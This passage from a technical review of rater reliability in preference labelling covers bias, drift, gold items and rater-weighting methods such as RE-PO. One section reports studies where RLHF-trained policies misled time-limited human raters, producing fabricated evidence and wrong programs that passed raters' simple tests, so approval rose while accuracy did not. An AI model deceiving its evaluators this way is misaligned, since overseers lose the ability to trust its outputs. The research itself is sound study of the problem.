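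The example does not include such a rise, since Eva's bias stays the same and only the quality gap shrinks. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the effects of style on votes were fairly stable between April and July 2025, which fits a constant bias better than a rising one. These effects are again averages over all voters, so opposite changes in individuals would cancel out.

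A rater's accuracy can also change when the task stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined 2,571 people who each labelled 200 images in one session. For 18 of them, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first hundred images and the second. That is under 1% of the group, and the task had clear answers, but a rater's lower score on a newer policy could still reflect fatigue or boredom.

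A direct test would therefore mix saved pairs from an old policy with pairs from the new one in the same session. The gold items would have to include close pairs, with the better answer longer in half of them and shorter in the other half. At a gap of 0.2, Eva would be right on about 19 of 20 items where the better answer is longer and about 3 of 20 where it is shorter. Forty items would be enough to reveal her bias, even though her overall accuracy of 54% would be almost the same as Finn's.

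## Answers that exploit raters' mistakes and standards that move

A rater's accuracy can fall because the two answers in each pair have become closer in quality. It can also fall because training has made the policy's mistakes harder to catch, or because the rater's idea of what counts as a mistake has changed.

### What training on approval selects for

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers and 400 of them are wrong. Half of the wrong answers contain an obvious mistake, which raters catch 90% of the time, and the other half contain a subtle one, which they catch 30% of the time. Raters approve every correct answer. Training on these judgements mainly discourages obvious mistakes, and its effect depends on what the policy writes instead.

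| | Obviously wrong | Subtly wrong | Wrong answers caught | All answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 200 | 60% | 76% |
| After, if right answers replace most obvious mistakes | 40 | 200 | 40% | 90% |
| After, if subtle mistakes replace most obvious ones | 40 | 360 | 36% | 86% |

In both cases, raters catch a smaller share of the wrong answers, although they judge exactly as before. Approval also rises in both, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the policy has become more accurate or only more convincing.

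Some raters may lose more accuracy than others. Gita checks programs by running them on simple inputs. She catches 80% of the wrong programs that fail on such inputs and 10% of the rest. Hugo reads the code and catches half of each kind. If four in five wrong programs fail on simple inputs, Gita catches 66% of all wrong programs and Hugo catches 50%. If training reduces that share to one in five, Gita catches 24% and Hugo still catches 50%. This reversal is likely if most raters check programs the way Gita does, because their labels determine which mistakes training removes.

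### An experiment with timed raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how well people judged a policy's outputs before and after RLHF. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a question about a long passage, picked one of two answers and argued for it. In the other, a coding model of similar size wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems. Raters judged each output as right or wrong instead of giving preference labels.

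For the questions, the researchers hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per output. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people 15 minutes to read. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Nobody saw the same question twice or knew which policy had produced an output. The researchers determined correctness using answers from people who had read the passages without a time limit and, for the programs, an average of 34 tests each.

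They trained the question-answering policy in two ways, once with a reward model trained on votes from Arena and once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
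|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. The share of outputs that were correct barely changed in any of the three settings, but the share that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points.

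After the model's training, raters also became more confident in some of their mistakes. In the question-answering task, they more often rated wrong answers as having a 100% chance of being right. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in ratings of 75%. Wen and colleagues warn against reading these ratings as true probabilities, since the payment scheme for programming discouraged raters from choosing 50%.

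An error rate of 58.5% on a yes-or-no judgement is worse than guessing. A rater of average accuracy in that setting would have a log-odds weight of 0.29 before training and −0.34 afterwards. If raters' errors were independent and equally likely on every question, a majority of three would have been right 61% of the time before training and 37% afterwards.

The decline was widespread, with error rates rising for 71% and 76% of raters in the two question settings and for nine of the ten programmers. People tried at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers trained policies directly on correctness, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often.

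The raters' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. The question-answering policy invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the evidence was more relevant and the arguments contradicted themselves less. For programming, raters wrote three to five tests of their own. Wrong programs from the trained policy could pass all of them, while wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so raters had to rely more on testing. In one example, the trained policy's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program. This resembles what happens to Gita, and it was likely here because the programming reward copied her method.

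### What the re-examination changed

The reason for these results is now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) and found that the reward models for the question task received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument. Without the passage, these models could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it.

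The policy received only the first 480 or so tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check these extracts, and it judged that they lacked enough information to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. A policy without that information can learn to argue better but can hardly learn to answer correctly. When the researchers re-ran the original training, the resulting models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

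They then corrected one of the three settings, question answering with the Arena reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the reasoning step but withheld the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall while the reward rose, as it had in the original run. In their summary, they attribute that problem entirely to the missing text, but this run shows that their other changes were enough to remove it. They had too little computing power to find out which change mattered. Their test is also narrower than the original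 claim, because raters can be misled when approval rises and accuracy stays flat.

The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem. It cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain this policy, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect there.

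The original authors reply that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who lack the time to check a long text. They add that truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions either choice, and that judges in the earlier work it followed had other information to help them check an argument.

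Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so its measurements stand. People with a few minutes per output judged the trained policies' outputs less accurately than the earlier ones. But the question-answering results are no longer good evidence that RLHF has this effect when the policy and the reward model can both see the relevant text. The corrected run doesn't rule out the effect either, because nobody tested whether the wrong answers that remained were harder for people to catch, as in the second row of the first table. The share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% in that run. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives a policy an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

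### Standards that shift when bad answers become rare

A rater's standard can change even if the answers stay the same. This probably happened on Arena, where Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that voters became more willing over time to reject both answers from pairs of models that had not changed.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots always came from the blue end. For the other, that share fell to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgements had hardly changed.

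This shift, which the researchers call prevalence-induced concept change, still occurred when they warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told participants to judge the same colour the same way throughout. It also occurred when they offered $10 to each of the five most consistent people, although the estimated effect was smaller with the offer. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer dots blue. The same pattern appeared in two further experiments, one with threatening faces and one with unethical research proposals. The samples were small, with 21 people in the first experiment, but the result recurred in all seven experiments.

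Arena voters may similarly have begun to call mediocre answers bad as bad ones became rarer. But they may also have raised their expectations after using better models elsewhere, or later voters may have been stricter than earlier ones.

Research on searching for rare targets usually finds the opposite, known as the low-prevalence effect. For example, when weapons become rare in simulated baggage X-rays, people miss a larger share of them.

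Signal detection theory describes both effects with two numbers. Imagine a rater who has to flag bad answers. Her sensitivity, d′, is how well she can tell bad answers from acceptable ones, and her criterion, c, is how much evidence she needs before she flags one. The standard model assumes that the evidence she perceives varies normally with a standard deviation of 1, around d′/2 for bad answers and −d′/2 for acceptable ones. Then

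share of bad answers flagged = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of acceptable answers flagged = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d′ = 2 and c = 0, she flags 84% of the bad answers and 16% of the acceptable ones. Prevalence-induced concept change lowers c, so she flags more of both. The low-prevalence effect raises c, so she flags fewer of both.

Raising c can make sense when bad answers are rare. If only 20% of answers are bad, the rater is right most often when c is ln(0.8/0.2)/d′, or 0.69. Her accuracy then rises from 84% to 89%, but she catches only 62% of the bad answers.

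The change also affects how much her vote should count. When c is 0, her vote multiplies the odds in favour of her verdict by 5.3, whether she flags the answer or passes it. When c is 0.69, flagging an answer multiplies the odds that it is bad by 13.7, but passing it multiplies the odds that it is acceptable by only 2.5. Her two verdicts then need separate weights, like those of the rater who leans toward the first position.

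### How feedback changes the direction

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) produced both effects with the same coloured dots. They cut dots in the blue half of the range from 50% to 10% of the total. Once blue became rare, participants called fewer dots blue if they learned after each dot whether they were right, and more dots blue if they didn't. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both conditions.

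The researchers suggest that people monitor their answers when they get no feedback and their errors when they do. Without feedback, a person may notice that she keeps answering "not blue", suspect that she is being too strict, and start saying "blue" more often. With feedback, she sees that most of her errors are now false alarms, so she says "blue" less often.

The evidence for the first of these shifts is weaker outside simple laboratory tasks. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) used a medical labelling app on which 803 people judged whether photographs of skin lesions showed melanoma. Each block of 80 photographs contained either 50% or 20% melanomas. With feedback, people were clearly stricter about calling a lesion melanoma when melanomas were rare. Without feedback, the average criterion became only slightly more lenient, moving from 0.34 to 0.31, which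 could easily be chance.

Blocks with feedback also affected how people judged the next block. People remained stricter after a block with few melanomas and were more lenient after one with many. The time between blocks, which could be more than a day, made no significant difference. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next one.

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) compared 25 novices with 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists. Participants judged whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, abnormal cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. With feedback, both groups became stricter when the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%, but the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly.

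*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 visual search comparisons from 29 publications. People became much stricter about reporting a target when targets were rare, and the shift was larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial. Sensitivity showed no consistent change. The average effect may be overestimated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

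### A field experiment with gold items

Many labelling projects give raters feedback through gold items, so the mix of gold items can change how raters judge everything else. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using the same labelling app that Wolfe had used.

They first reanalysed an experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the cells in a block were blasts and received no feedback. Individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. A majority vote of seven missed even more, and the miss rate rose as the researchers added votes. This follows from Condorcet's theorem when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The students shared the error because the rarity of blasts had made them all stricter about calling a cell a blast.

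In the field experiment, 290 people judged blood cells in contests with cash prizes. A third of the images were gold items, and people got feedback only on these. Among the remaining images, 20% were always blasts. The researchers randomly divided the app's users into four groups, varying two things:

- the share of blasts among the gold items, which was either 20% or 50%
- the form of the answer, which was either yes or no, or a probability on a slider

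When 20% of the gold items were blasts, individuals missed about 35 to 40% of the blasts in the other images and raised false alarms on 10 to 15% of the normal cells. When 50% of the gold items were blasts, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, even though the other images were the same. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

The researchers then combined nine judgements per image. When the gold items were 20% blasts, a vote on yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts. Averaging people's probabilities missed considerably fewer. To correct any remaining bias, the researchers transformed each probability p into f using

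ln(f/(1 − f)) = α·ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

and chose α and β so that the transformed probabilities fitted the gold items. A positive β raises every estimate. With α = 1 and β = 1.67, for instance, 36% becomes 75%.

Correcting each person separately made matters worse, and the averaged labels then missed about 55% of the blasts. Among images with an average corrected probability between 29% and 43%, about three quarters were blasts. Averaging caused part of the problem. If 20% of cells are blasts, a well-calibrated estimate of 36% is evidence for a blast, and nine such estimates together are strong evidence unless the raters share their errors. But their average is still 36%, which counts as a "no". A second correction, applied to the averages, cut the miss rate to about 9%, with a false alarm rate near 3%.

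Epping and colleagues recommend using separate gold items for feedback and for measurement. A developer can choose feedback items to counteract a known bias, but the measurement items should match the real mix of items. The study covers only one task with two possible answers. Two of its authors worked for Centaur Labs, the company that makes the app.

### From yes-or-no labels to pairwise choices

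Participants in all of these experiments judged one item at a time, nearly always with a yes or a no. None chose between two answers, so applying the results to preference labels is an inference. It is strongest where raters in a preference project also make absolute judgements, such as whether an answer is unsafe or whether both answers are bad. As the policy improves and bad answers become rare, raters without feedback might flag more borderline answers, while raters who get feedback on gold items might miss more of the bad ones.

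When a rater chooses between two answers, some of the shift in her standards should cancel, as a rater's offset does in PEBS. If she becomes stricter, her choice changes only if the new standard affects one answer more than the other. For example, while serious errors are common, she may prefer a clear answer with a small inaccuracy to a clumsy but accurate one. Once serious errors are rare, she may start to treat the small inaccuracy as a real error and pick the clumsy answer. Raters may not behave this way, but if they did, comparisons would give more weight to small flaws as the policy improved.

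Feedback on gold items could also teach raters a shortcut. Random order keeps them from learning that the first answer is usually right, but they could still learn to favor the longer one. If the longer answer is right in 90% of the gold items, feedback might push raters toward longer answers, just as frequent blasts pushed the app's users toward "yes". This too is conjecture, but it is another reason to make the shorter answer the right one in half of the gold items.

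### Raters who defer to AI suggestions

Raters increasingly work with a label or comment suggested by an AI system. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each of the ten screens showed a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. They scored the last seven screens, four of which contained an error.

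People with a more favourable view of AI missed more of the errors and were less accurate overall, although they rejected fewer correct figures than sceptical people did. The researchers had measured these attitudes in a survey a week earlier, which only 1,230 of the participants took. Attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so another difference between the groups could explain the result, although it persisted after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

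The experiment also randomly varied three features of the task. Participants who had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in the regression analysis. Showing three wrong figures at the start instead of three correct ones made no meaningful difference to later judgements. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve accuracy either, perhaps because the bonus was small or because people were already doing their best.

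The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules to recognise. A policy that stops making careless slips but still misapplies rules would leave raters with mostly this last kind of error.

These were judgements of single figures, but a rater who follows a suggested preference could behave the same way. If she accepts every suggestion, she is as accurate as the system that makes them, which in this experiment would have meant being right on three of the seven scored screens. If the suggestions were right 95% of the time, she would look like an excellent rater while missing every error. Gold items can expose her only if some of them come with a wrong suggestion.

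## Weights that go out of date or copy the model

How often a rater is right can change when answers get closer in quality, mistakes get subtler or standards shift. Weights that suited an earlier policy's answers are then stale, meaning they are wrong for the current ones. A developer can keep weights current by recomputing them during training from how often each rater agrees with the policy. But a rater then gains weight by agreeing with the policy even when the policy is wrong, so the weights reinforce whatever the policy has already learned.

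### When the best rater stops being the best

Ana, Ben and Cleo were right on 90%, 60% and 60% of pairs. Their log-odds weights were 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the weighted vote always followed Ana. Suppose that on a new policy's answers Ana is right only 55% of the time, while the other two stay at 60% and all three still err independently. With the old weights, the vote still follows Ana, and 55% of the labels are correct. A plain majority vote gets 62.4% right:

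- all three are right on 19.8% of pairs
- Ana and exactly one of the others are right on 26.4%
- Ben and Cleo are right and Ana is wrong on 16.2%

Ana's correct weight is now 0.20, too small for her to overrule the other two raters, so up-to-date weights would give the same labels as a majority vote. The old weights do better than a majority vote only while Ana is right more than 69% of the time.

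Stale weights do more damage when the developer uses them to set soft labels. If Ana prefers the first answer and the other two raters prefer the second, the old weights give Ana's choice an 80% chance of being better, but the true chance is now 35%.

If raters' accuracy falls only because the answers have become closer in quality, the weights of unbiased raters can keep the same ratio. The old weights may then still give the right winner, but the soft labels computed from them are too confident.

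The agreement rates give some warning of Ana's decline. Her agreement with each of the others falls from 58% to 51%, while Ben and Cleo still agree on 52% of pairs. But detecting a fall of that size between two raters takes about 400 shared comparisons, even if the developer knows the old rate exactly.

### How RE-PO estimates reliability

*RE-PO* (Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization; Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates rater reliability while it trains the policy. It starts from the Crowd-BT assumption that a rater reports the true preference with probability η and the opposite otherwise. Crowd-BT estimates a separate score for each item, whereas RE-PO takes the scores from the policy, using DPO's reward formula, so it can estimate reliability even when each pair has only one label. Training repeats four steps for each small batch of labels.

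1. For each label, calculate p, the probability that the policy's current scores give to the recorded choice. At the start of DPO training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so p is 0.5 for every label.
2. Combine p with the rater's reliability to get w, the estimated probability that the label is correct:

   w = p·η / (p·η + (1 − p)(1 − η))

3. Adjust the policy to reduce −w·log p − (1 − w)·log(1 − p). This treats w as a soft label.
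4. Move each rater's η toward the average w of her labels in the batch. In the main experiments η starts at 0.9, and each update keeps 90% of the old value and takes 10% from the new average.

In log-odds, the second step is simple addition:

ln(w/(1 − w)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(η/(1 − η))

The last term is the rater's log-odds weight. RE-PO thus combines her vote with the policy's as if the policy were a second rater with independent errors and accurate confidence. But the policy was trained on these same raters' labels, so it may share their mistakes.

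Cao and colleagues extend the method to any preference loss by calculating p as the logistic function of the loss for the reversed label minus the loss for the recorded one. With DPO's loss, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula. With a loss that doesn't come from a probability model, such as IPO's squared error, the new objective can differ from the original even when η is 1.

### What happens to a label that contradicts the policy

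Suppose a rater has a reliability of 0.8, so her log-odds weight is 1.39. If the policy assigns her choice a 20% probability, the log-odds of that choice are −1.39. The two cancel, and RE-PO gives her label a 50% chance of being correct. If the policy assigns her choice only a 5% probability, that chance falls to 17%.

The table also shows how strongly the label pulls the policy's score difference toward the recorded choice. This pull is 1 − p in DPO and w − p in RE-PO.

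| Policy's probability for her choice | Estimated chance that her label is correct | Pull in DPO | Pull in RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 17% | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 4% | 0.99 | 0.03 |

In DPO, labels that contradict the model pull on it strongly, which makes mistaken labels harmful but also lets a correct label fix a confident mistake. RE-PO weakens both effects considerably. With DPO's loss, a label with a very low w still pulls in its own direction as long as η is above one half, because w then stays above p. Cao and colleagues describe training as turning against such labels, which isn't quite what happens at any one step, but the pull is too weak to matter against many labels on the other side.

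Suppose 80% of labels on some type of pair favour answer A and 20% favour B. Ordinary DPO would estimate an 80% chance that a rater prefers A. If every rater's reliability is fixed at 0.8, RE-PO's best fit is a 100% chance that A is truly better, because the assumed error rate accounts for every vote for B. RE-PO does the same calculation whether the minority clicked carelessly, noticed a factual error that the others missed, or have different tastes. The result is an improvement in the first case, but in the other two it removes information that the developer needed.

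The reliability estimates can make this worse. For example, a policy might have learned to favour long answers and give the longer answer in every pair a 95% chance of being better. Suppose a rater who is always right picks the shorter answer in 30% of pairs. If the policy's probabilities stay fixed, her estimated reliability settles at 72%, and each of her votes for a shorter answer gets a 12% chance of being correct. A rater who always picks the longer answer is eventually estimated to be 100% reliable.

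The order in which the policy learns patterns may therefore matter. DPO training starts with no preference between any two answers, so the first patterns the policy learns from the labels become the standard for judging the remaining labels. If most raters share a habit that is easy to learn, such as favouring longer answers, RE-PO could learn it early and then give less weight to raters who don't share it. This follows from the formulas, but the RE-PO experiments don't test it.

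### The evidence for RE-PO

Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four preference methods, with and without RE-PO. RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all eight comparisons, by 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points. The largest gain was for Mistral with DPO, from 28.5% to 35.5%. Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain without estimating anything, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight comparisons.

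These runs provide little evidence about rater weights, because the data had no rater identifiers. RE-PO treated all the labels as coming from one rater with one reliability, so only p distinguished one label from another. The researchers then tested RE-PO with individual raters on MultiPref. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral, and gains were similar with a different language-model judge. But they compared RE-PO only with plain DPO, not with a version of RE-PO that used one shared reliability, so it is unclear whether the individual reliabilities contributed to the gains.

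The results also depend on the settings. For Mistral with DPO, starting η at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9 cut the length-adjusted win rate from 35.5% to about 31%, leaving less than half of the gain. When each update took only 1% or 0.1% from the new average, the raw win rate was 27.2% or 27.8%, below the 28.6% for plain DPO, although the researchers say that performance improved consistently over the range of settings they tried.

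Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values from any starting point if the policy's probabilities already match the true preferences. Those probabilities must also differ from 50% on some of each rater's pairs, because otherwise the labels would carry no information about the rater's reliability. The proof assumes unlimited data and a policy that stays fixed while the estimates are updated, so it doesn't cover a policy that is still learning preferences from unreliable raters.

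In a test with a small Qwen model, the researchers treated GPT-4o's choices as correct and added controlled amounts of noise to copies of a dataset, with each copy representing one rater. The estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones, including when one rater was stable and the other got steadily worse. This is evidence that the method works for careless mistakes. A better test of the self-confirming problem would have most of the simulated raters favour longer answers, so that the policy learned to favour them too.

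The RE-PO paper warns that the method could give high confidence to incorrect labels if the initial model is badly misaligned. It also says that on MultiPref the method lowers the reliability it assigns to raters who are inconsistent with "the model's evolving preferences". It describes these raters as noisy, but the labels alone can't establish that they are.

Two examples in the paper look like labelling errors. In one, the prompt asked for a single number identifying the topic of a text. The preferred answer gave the right number but then invented and solved a series of further problems, while the rejected answer gave the number and a one-line explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct. But the researchers chose the examples as illustrations. To measure how often RE-PO discounts good labels, experts could judge a random sample of the answer pairs with low-confidence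 labels, without seeing the original choices.

RGPO, described in the section on weighted votes, avoids this circularity because it estimates reliability before it trains the policy. But its weights can still go out of date, and they still favour mistakes that most raters share.

### Weighting single comparisons

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give a weight to each comparison instead of each rater. Their method, RW-DPO, models the chance of the recorded choice as

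w·p + (1 − w)(1 − p)

where p again comes from the policy. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the label uninformative, and 0 reverses it. With a separate weight for every label, the model could explain away any label it liked, so RW-DPO adds a penalty for weights below 1. If the policy agrees with a label or contradicts it only mildly, the weight stays at exactly 1. RE-PO, by contrast, attaches some doubt to nearly every label.

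RW-DPO addresses one form of the self-confirming problem. As training continues, the policy's score differences grow, so a fixed penalty would discount more and more labels, which would make the differences larger still. RW-DPO therefore divides every score difference by a robust estimate of their spread before it sets the weights. In the language-model experiments, it starts to discount a label when the policy contradicts it by more than 0.85 times this estimate. On the first pass, a label contradicted by an amount equal to the estimate gets a weight of 0.91, and one contradicted by three times the estimate gets 0.60.

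This prevents growing confidence alone from lowering more weights. It can't correct a policy that is confident in the wrong direction.

Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO can find the right direction of preference and most of the reversed labels even if a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof has demanding conditions:

- The score difference must be a linear function of fixed features of the two answers, which isn't true of a language model.
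- Each label must either report a normal Bradley-Terry choice or reverse it, with nothing in between.
- The pairs must become more clear-cut as the dataset grows. Recovering every reversed label takes true score differences of about ln n for n comparisons.
- The initial DPO fit must already point in nearly the right direction.

Preference data are far from meeting the third condition. The language-model experiment used n = 19,852 comparisons, which makes ln n 9.9. To meet the condition, a careful rater would have to pick the better answer 99.995% of the time on every pair. At a score difference of 2, even someone who knew the true scores and expected half of all labels to be reversed would misclassify 12% of them.

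Shared bias matters for the fourth condition. If errors are random, DPO can still learn roughly the right direction, only less strongly. But if raters err on exactly the pairs where the better answer is shorter, their labels always favour the longer answer, DPO learns to do the same, and RW-DPO starts from that fit. Luo and colleagues note that a minority of such errors can be enough to mislead the initial fit, and that RW-DPO would then stay close to it.

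In one simulation, the label errors depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The angle between the learned direction and the true one was 0.591 for DPO and 0.566 for RW-DPO. With correct labels it would have been 0.153, so RW-DPO removed only about 6% of the increase caused by the errors. RW-DPO did much better when all the reversed labels were on clear-cut pairs, detecting 95% of them and wrongly flagging only 0.8% of the other labels.

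The language-model experiment reversed up to 30% of labels at random and compared each trained policy with a baseline trained by DPO on the original labels. A reward model judged the answers. With 30% of labels reversed, ordinary DPO won 34.5% of comparisons against this baseline and RW-DPO won 55.1%.

However, that isn't good evidence that RW-DPO found the reversed labels. It flagged 30 to 31% of them, along with 11 to 13% of the labels that nobody had reversed, so at least half of the flagged labels were unaltered. An earlier method, PLC-DPO, did about as well on average (54.0% against 54.1%), although its corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than expected by chance. Some of the benefit probably comes from training less hard on contradicted labels, whether or not they are wrong.

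### Weights that climb to a ceiling

Rater weights can also reinforce themselves without a trained model. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* gives the rules for the labelling system mentioned earlier. Every rater starts with a weight of 1, which rises by 0.1 each time the rater agrees with the weighted vote and falls by 0.1 each time they disagree, staying between 0 and 2.

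The study tested these rules on simulated raters. Five were experts, five were mediocre and two were wrong more often than right. With three votes per item, the median final weight was 2.0 for both the experts and the mediocre raters, and 1.9 for the two bad ones.

Bad raters' weights can climb this high because their own votes help decide the majority they are checked against. For example, if a rater who is right 45% of the time votes with two others who are each right 70% of the time, and all three have equal weights, she agrees with the majority on 69% of items. At that rate, her weight gains 0.038 per item on average and reaches the ceiling after about 26 items. Leaving each rater's vote out when checking her would remove this effect. With seven votes per item, a single vote mattered less, and the bad raters' median weight fell to 0.4.

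In the real system, a trained classifier can also vote. Once it passes a quality check, it starts with a weight of 1 and follows the same rules. The study warns that the classifier could then reinforce its own errors. It suggests limiting the classifier's weight and sending a fixed share of items to people only, but tests neither. Sending some items to people only is particularly useful because it provides labels that the classifier hasn't influenced. A developer using RE-PO could similarly estimate reliability on pairs kept out of the policy's training.

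### Using newer evidence

Developers can fix stale weights most directly by estimating them again for each new policy, but each estimate then has less data. MultiPref raters gave 184 labels on average. If those were spread over 14 batches, the number in the Llama 2 collection, each rater would give about 13 labels per batch. Even if the developer knew all 13 right answers, chance would move a rater's measured accuracy of 75% by about 12 percentage points either way. A prior helps by pulling estimates toward the average, but it also hides real changes.

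Some changes in rater accuracy are too fast for weights to track. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing preference labels for similar changes within a rater, though it treats them as possible rather than established.

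A developer can discount old evidence gradually instead of discarding it at each new batch. Suppose Ana has answered 200 gold items with 90% accuracy, and then her accuracy drops to 55%. The table shows the average number of new gold items needed before her estimated accuracy falls below 69%, the point at which the old weights become worse than a majority vote.

| Discount on old evidence, per new gold item | New items needed | Typical chance error in the estimate |
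|---|---|---|
| None | about 290 | 2 points |
| 2% | about 45 | 3 to 5 points |
| 10% | about 9 | 7 to 11 points |

A larger discount on old evidence makes reliability estimates respond faster but less precise, and the best discount depends on how often raters change. RE-PO's moving average also discounts old evidence, but that evidence is each rater's agreement with the policy, so a larger discount only makes the estimates follow the policy more quickly.

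*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* trains a network to decide whether a person or a model should handle the next case, using a record of whether the person was right on recent cases. The network can respond to patterns such as recovery after a break. But the record covers only cases that the person handled and someone later checked, and the results of those checks may be late, wrong or missing. For preference labels, such results would usually exist only for gold items.

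Multiplicative updates also use one gold item at a time. In the weighted majority algorithm, each rater starts with a weight of 1, and every mistake halves it. If the best of n raters makes m mistakes, the weighted vote makes at most about 2.4 × (m + log₂ n) mistakes. This bound holds even if the raters' errors are correlated, but it compares the vote only with the single rater who was best over the whole period.

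That makes the basic version slow to adjust when the best rater changes. After 200 gold items, Ana would have made about 20 mistakes and Ben 80, so her weight would be 2⁶⁰ times his. If she then made mistakes on 45% of items and he on 40%, his weight would take about 1,200 more items to catch up with hers. Preventing any weight from falling below a hundredth of the largest one would cut this to about 130, but poor raters would always keep some influence.

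### Rater drift in educational testing

People who mark essays may become stricter or more lenient over several days, and researchers in educational testing have developed models for this. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, gives each rater a separate severity for each period. A rater's chance of giving a high score depends on the writer's ability minus that severity. Earlier models estimated each period separately, but Uto links them:

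severity in period t ~ Normal(severity in period t − 1, σ_j)

The standard deviation σ_j measures how much rater j drifts. It is close to zero for a steady rater, so the model can combine evidence from all periods. The more a rater drifts, the larger σ_j is and the more their latest scores count, so the developer doesn't have to choose one discount for everybody.

In simulations, linking the periods reduced the typical error in estimated severity, on a scale where writers' ability has a standard deviation of 1:

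| Raters per essay | Periods estimated separately | Periods linked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.244 | 0.165 |
| Three | 0.336 | 0.247 |
| Two | 0.401 | 0.277 |

The absolute gain was largest with two raters per essay, which is closest to how developers collect preference labels. But the simulated data followed the linked model, so these figures show its advantage when its assumptions hold. Dividing the work into more periods also increased the linked model's error, from 0.163 with three periods to 0.240 with five when ten raters each marked all 100 essays.

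Uto also tested the model on 134 real essays. Ten raters marked a quarter of them on each of four days. Most raters' severity stayed steady, but one's changed every day and another became more lenient over the first three days. Five further raters followed special instructions, and the model detected the resulting patterns in their marks. One was told to become gradually stricter, and the model's estimate of that rater's severity rose from −1.19 to 0.32.

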